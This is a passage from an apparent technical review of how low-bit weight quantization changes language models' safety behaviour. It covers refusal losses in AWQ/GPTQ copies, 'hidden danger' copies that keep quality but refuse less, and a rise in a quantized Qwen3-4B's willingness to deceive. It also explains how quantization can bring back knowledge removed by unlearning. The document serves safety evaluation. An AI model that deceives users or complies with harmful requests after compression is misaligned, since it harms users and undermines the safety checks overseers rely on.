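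NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses the same codes as MXFP4, but only 16 weights share a scale, and the scale is an 8-bit floating-point number that need not be a power of two. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) gives its size as 4.5 bits per weight, excluding one extra scale for the whole tensor. *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) reports that NVFP4 has a lower rounding error than MXFP4 but covers a narrower range of magnitudes. Both are storage formats and do not set an objective for quantization. Plain rounding minimizes the error of each weight at a given scale, but software can also combine either format with a method such as GPTQ.

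### What the objectives leave out

All of these methods are designed to keep the quantized model's weights, or its layer outputs on calibration text, close to the original's. None of their objectives includes a term for refusal. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) regard this as a basic gap in standard quantization and propose adding such a term.

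The omission can matter because some error always remains, and the objective penalizes an error that changes the first word of a refusal no more than any other error of the same size. The rounding also depends on the calibration text. Wee and colleagues calibrated with 128 samples of Wikipedia text, a common choice. Such text contains few harmful requests and hardly any refusals, so the inputs that matter most for refusing probably have little influence on the rounding. Testing the quantized model would show whether refusals suffer in practice.

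### Why two "4-bit" files hold different weights

Kaya made several 4-bit copies of the same small models and measured how much less probability each copy assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The table gives the increase in negative log-likelihood per token, where 0 means no change.

| 4-bit copy | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | 0.026 |
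| Mixed 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | 0.114 | 0.028 |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| AWQ, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.080 | 0.032 |
| GPTQ, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 9.335 | 0.043 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | 0.069 |

The three copies with groups of 64 have the same format and size but different weights, because the software chose the codes differently. GPTQ worked on Llama but failed outright on Qwen, and Kaya excluded the Qwen copy from the safety tests.

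Publishers' own choices explain some of the differences between files with the same preset name. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined Q4_K_M files of three Qwen3.5 models from one popular publisher. The publisher had used its own mixture of tensor types, which differed from llama.cpp's standard preset in 75 to 100 tensors, but the model card listed only the name "Q4_K_M". Small differences in the calibration statistics can also change the weights. When Liu and Tsai recomputed the importance matrix for the smallest model from the same text, the values differed from the published ones by a median of about 0.005%, which changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors.

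A quantized file can also have higher precision than its name indicates. The rows of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B are 896 weights wide, which is not a multiple of 256, so k-quant super-blocks don't fit and llama.cpp falls back to 4-bit types for most of the model's weight matrices. Patodiya found that, as a result, files labelled 2-bit and 3-bit hold 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight.

### The audit of 305 Ollama files

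Patodiya also tested whether the 305 Ollama files work at all. The files covered every code-capable chat model of up to 8 GB in 15 model lines, and 291 were quantized while 14 were 16-bit.

The screen used 15 short Python tasks from the 164 in HumanEval+. Patodiya picked them from the tasks that 23 working copies of Qwen2.5-Coder had all solved, so a working file from that family should solve nearly all of them. The screen flagged a file if it solved at most two tasks while high-precision copies of the same model typically solved at least eight. Patodiya then tested the flagged files on all 164 tasks and classed those that solved under 10% as non-functional. The screen took a median of 30 seconds per file.

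Seven files (2.3%) were suspect, and testing on the full set confirmed all seven. Six solved no tasks and the seventh solved six. Four were 2-bit and 3-bit copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one was a 2-bit copy of Phi-3.5-mini, and two were low-bit copies of Llama 3.2 1B. All seven were among the 48 files with 2-bit or 3-bit presets and at most four billion parameters. None crashed. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, the 2-bit Qwen file produced unrelated words until it hit the length limit. One of the 3-bit files wrote a fluent introduction, a function header and a description, but no code.

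To check whether the files had been damaged, Patodiya downloaded the original weights of the Qwen and Phi models and quantized them at the same levels without an importance matrix. The four Qwen files matched the rebuilt ones in all 434 tensors. The Phi file matched in all 197 once the rebuild stored 32 attention tensors at 2 bits, where current llama.cpp uses 3. So these five files weren't damaged, since each was exactly what llama.cpp produces from the released weights with those settings. Patodiya didn't rebuild the two Llama files, because access to the original weights requires accepting a licence.

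The Qwen files were then rebuilt with an importance matrix, using the same weights, software and tensor types. The ranges below cover different calibration texts, including Wikipedia articles and Python code.

| Preset | Tasks solved without matrix | Tasks solved with matrix | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 66,391 | 14–15 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 | 920 | 214–217 |
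| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 333 | 71–73 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 373 | about 70 |

For comparison, the 16-bit original has a perplexity of 11.5, and Ollama's 4-bit file solves 132 tasks. The matrix therefore partly restored three of the four presets. The restored 2-bit file did better than the 3-bit ones, and Patodiya has no explanation for this. The improvement also can't be attributed to the calibration text alone, because supplying a matrix makes llama.cpp use a different scale search for these types.

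Quantizing without an importance matrix doesn't always break a model. With the same uncalibrated presets, the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still solved 13 to 15 of the 15 screening tasks. Kurt quantized Llama 3.1 8B to Q3_K_S with llama.cpp's default command, which uses no matrix, and its average score on five benchmarks fell only from 69.5 to 65.5. File size doesn't explain the failures either, because an uncalibrated 4-bit version of the 3B model solved all 15 tasks, and its file was only slightly larger than the broken Q3_K_L one. llama.cpp requires a matrix for its lowest-bit types, but not for Q2_K or the Q3_K presets.

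So a file can be made faithfully and still not work. Rebuilding it shows where it came from and rules out tampering or damage, but it has to be run to find out whether it works. Patodiya missed this distinction in the first version of the audit and concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective after comparing the broken files with another publisher's calibrated copies.

A perplexity test would have caught all five rebuilt failures, whose perplexity was 27 to 5,700 times that of their originals. Perplexity is less useful for measuring partial damage, since a calibrated Q3_K_M file with six times the original's perplexity still solved 76 tasks. The audit covered only Python programming, so a file that passed could still have lost other abilities, including the ability to refuse. The 2-bit Qwen file, which produced gibberish, would probably get a perfect score on a safety test that counted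 only fulfilled requests.

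## Measured changes in safety behavior after weight quantization

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether model copies that still write well also still refuse. It measured both abilities in 51 versions of six models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Forty versions were GGUF files, ranging from 16-bit to Q2_K. The other eleven were 4-bit copies, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ.

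Each version received 735 prompts that tested quality, such as summaries, questions and programming tasks, and 468 that tested safety. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same data, lists the safety prompts as 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 multiple-choice questions about social bias and 50 questions that invite common falsehoods.

### The "hidden-danger" rule

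Kadadekar is concerned about publishers who check quality first and test safety only if something looks wrong. A copy is a *hidden danger* if its quality score falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B clearly meets this definition. Its BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text in meaning, did not change, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 20.9 points.

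Nine copies met the rule, and a tenth came close, but its quality loss was just over the limit. The last column shows which losses exceed 18.3 points, the smallest change that the safety tests can reliably detect, according to Chimeraforge.

| Copy | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate | Over 18.3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | yes |
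| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | yes |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | no |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | no |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | no |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 | no |

All five losses above the limit are in AWQ or GPTQ copies of models with about three billion parameters or fewer. The four AWQ and GPTQ copies missing from the table lost refusals too. The two Qwen2.5 1.5B copies also collapsed in quality, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

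GGUF files did much better than GPTQ and AWQ files of similar size. At Q5_K_M and above, the refusal rate measured by a judge model changed by at most 2.7 points in any file. The maximum was the same at Q4_K_M, but one of the six files failed Kadadekar's release rules, which also include other safety results. The largest change was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K, compared with 51.4 for GPTQ and 56.8 for AWQ. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as a cautious lower limit and still requires a review of each model.

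Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, for 36 pairs of measures. Every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. Such mixed signs would be expected if quality and safety were unrelated, because a pair would then have them across six models about 31 times out of 32. The correlations still show that a good quality score is not evidence of good refusals, which is enough for Kadadekar's argument.

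### How firm the refusal losses are

The losses of 12 to 68 points were measured by phrase matching, which exaggerated the worst ones. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of replies with a recognised refusal phrase fell from 93.6% to 25.5%. When a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, scored the replies, the loss was 44 points, which is still severe, and the copy refused 55.7% of the time. For Phi-2 under GPTQ, the refusal rate was 3.2% by phrase matching and 41.9% by the judge model's scoring. Quantization had changed how the models worded their refusals as well as how often they refused, and Kadadekar built a screening test on this drift in wording.

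The smaller losses are less certain. Even in Mistral's Q4_K_M GGUF file, phrase matching missed most refusals and gave a refusal rate 65 points below the judge's. A fall of 12 to 16 points in recognised phrases could therefore partly reflect new wording rather than fewer refusals. However, when Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies, it agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and all ten copies stayed in the same categories. No human checked the labels.

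The smallest model's quality scores are also questionable. Its AWQ and GPTQ copies scored more than 8 points higher on BERTScore than the 16-bit version, which is strange because quantization discards information. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* gives the more plausible explanation, that the gains are artifacts of degenerate, repetitive output. Chimeraforge's safety report suggests that the copies wrote longer, more coherent text because they complied with harmful prompts, but that can't be the reason, since the quality scores came from a separate set of ordinary tasks. If the output was degenerate, someone reading the replies would have noticed a problem, so the two Llama 3.2 3B copies are better examples of hidden danger than these two.

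A difference in software also weakens the evidence that AWQ and GPTQ are much less safe than GGUF at about four bits. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files, including the 16-bit baselines, in llama.cpp through Ollama, but ran the AWQ copies in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ copies in AutoGPTQ. The AWQ and GPTQ copies therefore differed from their baselines in software as well as in weights. Budathoki and colleagues found that a different chat template alone can change attack success by tens of points in models of this size. Testing the 16-bit models in the AWQ and GPTQ software would show how much of the loss came from quantization.

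### Audits in which refusals mostly held

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a far more reassuring result with one of the same formats. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran nearly every combination at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, which produced about 322,000 replies. Six judge models labeled the replies.

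For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy's attack success rate was the same as the original's or lower. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature changed average attack success only modestly, but it made vulnerable models inconsistent, with the measure of unstable decisions reaching 53.0% at temperature 1. Quantization and temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Prasad and Pal conclude that 4-bit copies of strongly safety-trained models can be reasonable to use, but that a safety claim at high temperature needs several samples per prompt.

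AWQ left refusals about as strong as before, or stronger, in seven of Prasad and Pal's models, but severely weakened them in some of Kadadekar's. The quantization format alone therefore can't explain how refusals change.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized variants of four models and found that no quantization method was best across models, precisions and tests. They wrote 1,067 difficult safety questions, and people labelled 4,268 of the models' answers. A smaller version of the study gives details for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. At 4 bits, QUIK preserved safety best in Llama and worst in Mistral, while AWQ was best in Mistral but caused a visible drop in Llama. The losses were larger at 2 bits, especially for Llama.

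Some of the 66 variants were made with *quantization-aware training*, which continues to train the model while simulating the rounding. These tended to be less safe than variants rounded after training. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, report that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found this too. They connect it with evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. If that is right, the extra training reduces safety, and the lower precision is only part of the cause.

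Al Hakim and colleagues describe the earlier literature on ordinary rounding after training as inconclusive. In their summary, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that moderate quantization may improve resistance to jailbreaks while excessive quantization weakens it. Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found that quantized models were more resistant to attacks written for other models but more vulnerable to attacks aimed at them directly.

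### Deception and ordinary requests

A model can keep refusing dangerous requests and still change in other ways. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 300 prompts from each of four test sets. DeceptionBench measures whether a model goes along with requests to deceive, and SORRY-Bench measures whether it fulfils unsafe requests. WildChat-nontoxic contains harmless requests from real users, and InFoBench contains precise instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled the replies.

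| Version of Qwen3-4B | Deceives | Fulfils unsafe requests | Succeeds on real users' requests | Follows precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 42.7% | 14.7% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| 8-bit | 47.0% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 80.3% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 45.3% | 11.0% | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 53.7% | 19.0% | 57.7% | 82.3% |

With 300 prompts, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 8 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming the two sets of replies are independent. Near 15%, the threshold is about 6 points. The 11-point rise in deception after plain rounding easily passes this test, the 8-point loss on real users' requests just passes, and none of the changes in unsafe requests pass. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that deception changed more because its prompts are subtler and sometimes morally grey, whereas SORRY-Bench contains more obvious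 violations. This explanation fits the figures, but the evidence comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model.

In Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. It also raised the share of highly repetitive replies from 3.1% to 42% and lowered success on programming tasks from 41.5% to 9.1%. When a user asked to be insulted, the quantized model kept repeating itself about not "insinuating" anyone. A model in this state has lost many other abilities along with its safety training, and some of its apparent compliance may be useless text.

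### Stereotypes

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested whether much larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, rebut a stereotype when asked to continue an article that opens with one, a task that refusal tests leave out. The original models often rebutted the stereotype, either by correcting it in the text or by declining to continue. Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge, counted a rebuttal in 85.6% of the original Qwen's answers and 63.4% of Gemma's.

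Ferrara measured the actual bits per weight of each file because the labels are misleading. The files labeled "3-bit" stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. From 8.5 bits down to 4.0, the rebuttal rate changed by −1.1 to +4.4 points. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell sharply in every model. The table also includes Bonsai-27B, which another company trained from Qwen3.6-27B to work with 1-bit weights.

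| Model | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Change among answers that continue the article | Change in endorsements of the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | −19.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | −27.5 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | −25.0 | +20.4 |

The two Qwen copies repeated the opening and then stopped in 26% of answers at 2.79 bits and 53% at 2.27 bits. Almost all of the 2.79-bit copy's loss is therefore in writing ability. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and supported the stereotype more often. Gemma mainly stopped adding corrections, and Bonsai mainly stopped declining.

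A refusal test would have missed most of these changes. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests, and the 2.79-bit Qwen copy scored about the same as before on every standard check. Gemma's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was small compared with the drop in its rebuttals.

Gemma's result, however, depends heavily on the judge. With Gemini as a second judge, Gemma's loss of rebuttals was 9.8 points instead of 27.6, and its rise in endorsements was 5.0 points instead of 16.9. The two judges gave similar results for Bonsai. On 80 answers that a person also labelled, both judges counted too many rebuttals, so the measured changes are more reliable than the rates themselves.

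Multiple-choice bias tests can hide changes in a different way. Ferrara's review of earlier work includes a finding that 3-bit quantization turned 6 to 21% of previously unbiased answers into stereotypical ones. According to the review, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that such flips often cancel out in the overall score, which produces churn without much shift, as in the ten-prompt example earlier.

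### Languages other than English

Safety training is often weaker outside English, so quantization might do more harm there. Al Hakim and colleagues tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that it deteriorated most in Korean and Arabic. Ferrara's second test set covers eight languages, but each language has different questions, about its own nationality, so differences in the results could come from either language or content. For now, the evidence that non-English safety suffers more comes mainly from Al Hakim and colleagues.

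They also report that quantization consistently reduces fairness, but their own figures support this less well. They applied five quantization methods to Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, Qwen's combined score improved under all five. On a test of biased toxicity labels, Llama's score changed by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma's score fell by 0.074 under AWQ, but its original score of 0.487 was already about the same as guessing. The direction of change seems to depend on the model and the test.

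### Knowledge that a developer tried to remove

Some developers use *unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or dangerous technical knowledge. Wee and colleagues cite a paper titled *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization*. Such a failure could result from the way quantization rounds a model's weights.

Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.12 to 0.14. In a 4-bit block with a scale of 0.10, both values round to 0.10, so the quantized weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. An 8-bit block covering the same range has a scale of about 0.0055, so the two values get different codes. If unlearning makes only small changes, a 4-bit copy could therefore bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone from the 16-bit model, while an 8-bit copy would not.

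Rounding does not erase every small change, though. If the available values are 0.10 apart and the weights are spread evenly between them, a change of 0.02 pushes about one weight in five over a rounding boundary, and each of those weights moves by the full 0.10. The average change survives, but in a much coarser form. The forgotten knowledge returns if this coarser change no longer suppresses it. A test on the 16-bit model can't show whether this happens, so anyone relying on unlearning has to repeat the knowledge test on the quantized copy.

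### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Ferrara sampled five answers per prompt and checked how often a prompt switched between producing some endorsement of a stereotype and none. For the Qwen copies from Q8 to Q4, 9 to 13% of the prompts in the multilingual test set switched, as would be expected from repeatedly sampling one unchanged model. Without such a baseline, researchers could mistake those switches for damage. But noise can't explain losses of 40 points or more. Kaya compared 4-bit copies with matched disturbances of the weights and traced shifts in refusal to the particular rounding error, not just the number of bits.

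The choice of judge affects the measured size of an effect and sometimes whether any effect appears. Changing the judge reduced the largest loss Kadadekar reported by about a third and Gemma's loss of rebuttals by almost two-thirds. On SORRY-Bench, Agnihotri and colleagues measured a rise of 4.3 points from a baseline of 14.7% with one judge and 8.2 points from a baseline of 35.9% with another. The second test also used more prompts. Absolute rates can't be compared between audits that used different judges.

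The choice of test prompts matters just as much. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama with its refusal behavior deliberately removed. Their open-ended questions clearly revealed the removal, but a multiple-choice safety test did not distinguish this version from the normal model. 4-bit copies averaged higher scores than the originals on the same multiple-choice test, but because the test missed the removed refusals, this is weak evidence that the copies' safety held. Kadadekar's refusal rates are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that they combine the 100 plain requests with the 120 jailbreak prompts. A user who never attempts a jailbreak might see a smaller change.

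Calibration data could also contribute to changes in safety behavior, since AWQ and GPTQ both depend on it. Chen and colleagues varied the data used during quantization, including sets chosen only for usefulness. The studies by Kadadekar and by Prasad and Pal differ in models, judges, prompts and software as well, so comparing their AWQ results can't isolate the effect of the calibration text.

Very low precision is a more consistent predictor of degraded behavior. Kadadekar, Kharinaev and colleagues, and Ferrara all found larger losses at around two bits than at four, in models from about 1 to 31 billion parameters. Some models refused less often, others gave fewer rebuttals, and some lost the ability to write at all. Results at around four bits are mixed, and most of the severe failures occurred in small models.

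The other notable factor is model size. In each of the three model families that these audits tested at two sizes, safety declined more in the smaller model.

| Models and format | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, AWQ | refusal rate | −62 | −23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, GPTQ | refusal rate | −68 | −21 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, AWQ | refusal rate | −25 | −14 |
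| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, GPTQ | refusal rate | −48 | −19 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, plain 4-bit rounding | unsafe requests fulfilled | +21 | +4 |

The first four rows come from Kadadekar and share the software problem. The baseline for Qwen2.5 7B was an 8-bit file. The last row comes from Agnihotri and colleagues, who used a different format and judge, so the pattern does not depend on one laboratory. Ferrara's results extend the pattern to Qwen at 27 billion parameters, where refusals of plainly harmful requests held even at 2.79 bits.

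Expecting models above 70 billion parameters to keep their safety behavior at least as well as smaller ones is an extrapolation, because Kadadekar explicitly excludes 70-billion-parameter and frontier models from the paper's claim. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tests refusals in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it quantizes the KV cache, not the weights.

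## Why the same bit width can raise or lower refusals

Most of the models Prasad and Pal tested kept their refusals after 4-bit AWQ quantization, but some of the models Kadadekar tested lost many of theirs. There are four competing explanations. Safety training may be fragile, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding weakens it. The particular pattern of rounding errors may matter, so that when two files have equally large errors, one can refuse more than the original model and the other less. Rounding may damage the parts of a model that matter for safety more than the rest. Or quantization may make a model worse at everything, including refusing.

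Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, argue for general fragility. They suggest that safety training can leave a model at a sharp boundary, where small deviations turn refusal into compliance. For a model with weights $\theta$, they measure this as

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[f(\theta+\rho v)\big]-f(\theta)$$

where $f$ is the safety-training loss, $v$ is random noise and $\rho$ is its size. A positive value means that noise makes the model less safe on average. Some evidence points the other way. *Compressed but Compromised?* found that quantization down to 4 bits made models more resistant to jailbreaks, and that only heavier compression made them more vulnerable. Kaya also cites work by Peng and colleagues (2024) in which random weight changes left average safety intact up to a certain size.

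### How a small change reverses a decision

Suppose a model's reply can begin with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Here", which leads to an answer. The *margin* $m$ is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here". At a margin of 0.4, greedy decoding refuses every time. If rounding lowers the margin by 0.5, to −0.1, greedy decoding answers every time. Under sampling at temperature 1, the probability of refusing is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which falls only from 0.60 to 0.48. A refusal with a margin of 5 would survive the same change.

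Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, worked out how often such reversals should happen. They studied reward models, which score candidate replies instead of writing them, so their margin is the difference between two scores. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every margin, then

$$P(\text{flip}\mid m)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

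With $\sigma=0.5$, a decision with a margin of 0.4 flips 21% of the time, and one with a margin of 1.5 flips about 0.1% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. In the Qwen3 reward models, the share of decisions with margins that small fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. If refusals behave like these scores, this drop would help explain why the smaller model lost more safety in each model family that the audits tested at two sizes.

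Noise can change a rate even when it favors neither direction. When Shewale and colleagues applied plain 4-bit rounding to the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 258 correct decisions became wrong and 110 wrong ones became correct. A wrong decision was about three times as likely to flip as a correct one (30% against 10%), but there were seven times as many correct decisions. Noise can similarly lower the refusal rate of a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, because the model gives few compliant replies that could turn into refusals.

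### Where the margin theories fail

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose a different rule. From sixteen models, they conclude that quantization mainly shrinks margins, roughly in proportion, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. The new margin is approximately

$$m' = c\,m+b$$

with $c$ usually below 1. Shrinkage alone can't reverse a greedy decision, since a margin of 0.4 with $c=0.75$ is still 0.3. A reversal needs either the shared offset $b$ or some leftover noise. The offset could also explain shifts in both directions, because a negative $b$ pushes every close call towards compliance and a positive one pushes it towards refusal.

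Other studies support the rule only in part. Shewale and colleagues found shrinkage, but including it did not improve their predictions on new data. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which covers models that fill in many tokens at once, the disturbance had no preferred direction. About half of near ties flipped, 47% in one model and 51% in another.

The noise formula also predicts too few flips, including among refusals. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) compared random weight noise with real 4-bit errors on the first token of a reply. According to Kaya's summary, the weakest refusals in the original model were the ones that broke, but more broke than the noise model predicted. Shewale and colleagues found the same problem in language models that judge replies by writing a verdict. The formula predicted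 that 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of the flipped verdicts had margins of three to five times $\sigma$, where flips should almost never occur. A small margin is therefore a sign that a reply is at risk of flipping, but it can't be used to predict whether the overall refusal rate will rise or fall.

### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya ran the most direct test of whether the model or the rounding error determines if refusals rise or fall. Kaya used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B with greedy decoding, and set the main tests before collecting the data for them. The main 4-bit copies used plain rounding in groups of 64 weights.

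In the first condition, the *forced start*, the model continued from eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, as in the 8-bit comparison described earlier. This tests how reliably the model refuses after a compliant opening. It isn't a realistic attack, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly. In the second condition, the *free start*, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own replies. The table shows the change at 4 bits, in percentage points, in the share of requests the model fulfilled.

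| Condition | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |

Only the two shifts in bold were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No 8-bit copy shifted significantly in either condition.

Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% under the judge model's labels. Kaya's labels gave a much larger rise of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. With no tokens supplied, the original fulfilled 1.6% of the requests and the 4-bit copy fulfilled 4.3%. These figures are closer to what a user making plain requests would encounter.

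Llama's rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but the copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. It had become more likely to refuse requests in that style, with no sign that it was better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening on the same jailbreak prompts, the rate fell by only 1.3 points. The larger drop therefore depended on Llama generating its own first words, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding about the opening tokens.

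Small tests can be misleading. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10 points more often than the original, but on 400 new prompts the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant.

A general loss of ability explains these results poorly. Of the formats Kaya compared across all three models, MXFP4 most reduced the probability of the original models' harmless replies, yet it moved Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate by only −0.7 points. Llama lost the least probability of the three models at 4 bits but had the largest free-start shift. Kaya did not run a task benchmark, so another measure of ability might still track refusals.

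### Artificial errors of the same size

Kaya built model copies with fake errors to separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $\widehat W$ is its 4-bit version, the rounding error is $E=\widehat W-W$. The four-weight block used earlier to explain rounding (0.12, −0.30, 0.07, 0.70) illustrates what each kind of fake error does.

| Version | Error added to each weight | Resulting weights |
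|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | −0.02, 0, +0.03, 0 | 0.10, −0.30, 0.10, 0.70 |
| Mirrored | +0.02, 0, −0.03, 0 | 0.14, −0.30, 0.04, 0.70 |
| Shuffled | +0.03, 0, 0, −0.02 | 0.15, −0.30, 0.07, 0.68 |
| Gaussian | +0.010, −0.020, −0.015, +0.024 | 0.130, −0.320, 0.055, 0.724 |
| Half size | −0.01, 0, +0.015, 0 | 0.11, −0.30, 0.085, 0.70 |

The first four versions disturb the block by the same total amount (the square root of the summed squares is 0.036). In the experiment, Kaya shuffled errors within groups of 64 weights and matched the Gaussian noise to each full row. As a check, adding the real error to the 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts (+4.8 and −10.7 points).

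| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random draws changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, so disturbing the weights this much does not by itself cause a large shift in one direction in either model. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift. Neither copy with the reversed error differed significantly from its original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. The half-size error in Llama barely changed its predictions of ordinary text, probably too little for a perplexity test to detect, but still lowered compliance by 5.8 points.

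A simple approximation accounts for the pattern. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small error $e_i$, a margin changes by about

$$\Delta m\approx\sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial w_i}\,e_i$$

Each term in the sum multiplies the error in one weight by the margin's sensitivity to that weight. Flipping the sign of every error therefore flips the sign of the sum, halving the errors halves it, and shuffling them pairs errors with the sensitivities of other weights. In both models, the shift did grow almost in proportion to the size of the error.

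But the same approximation would apply to any fixed pattern, including random noise. The mirrored and rescaled copies show that a given pattern has its own direction, but only the random draws test whether rounding errors move refusals further than random errors of the same size. Both real copies moved further than all six of their draws. For Llama, though, one shuffled draw reached −7.3 points and one Gaussian draw +6.5, so the real error could just be an unlucky draw. Six draws is also a small sample, and Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of draws.

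*Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that comparing rounding with a single draw of noise can be misleading. A 0.6-billion-parameter model answered 35.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly after 4-bit rounding, 38.6% under one draw of matching noise and 33.4% under another, so whether rounding looks worse or better than noise depends on the draw.

### What changes inside the model

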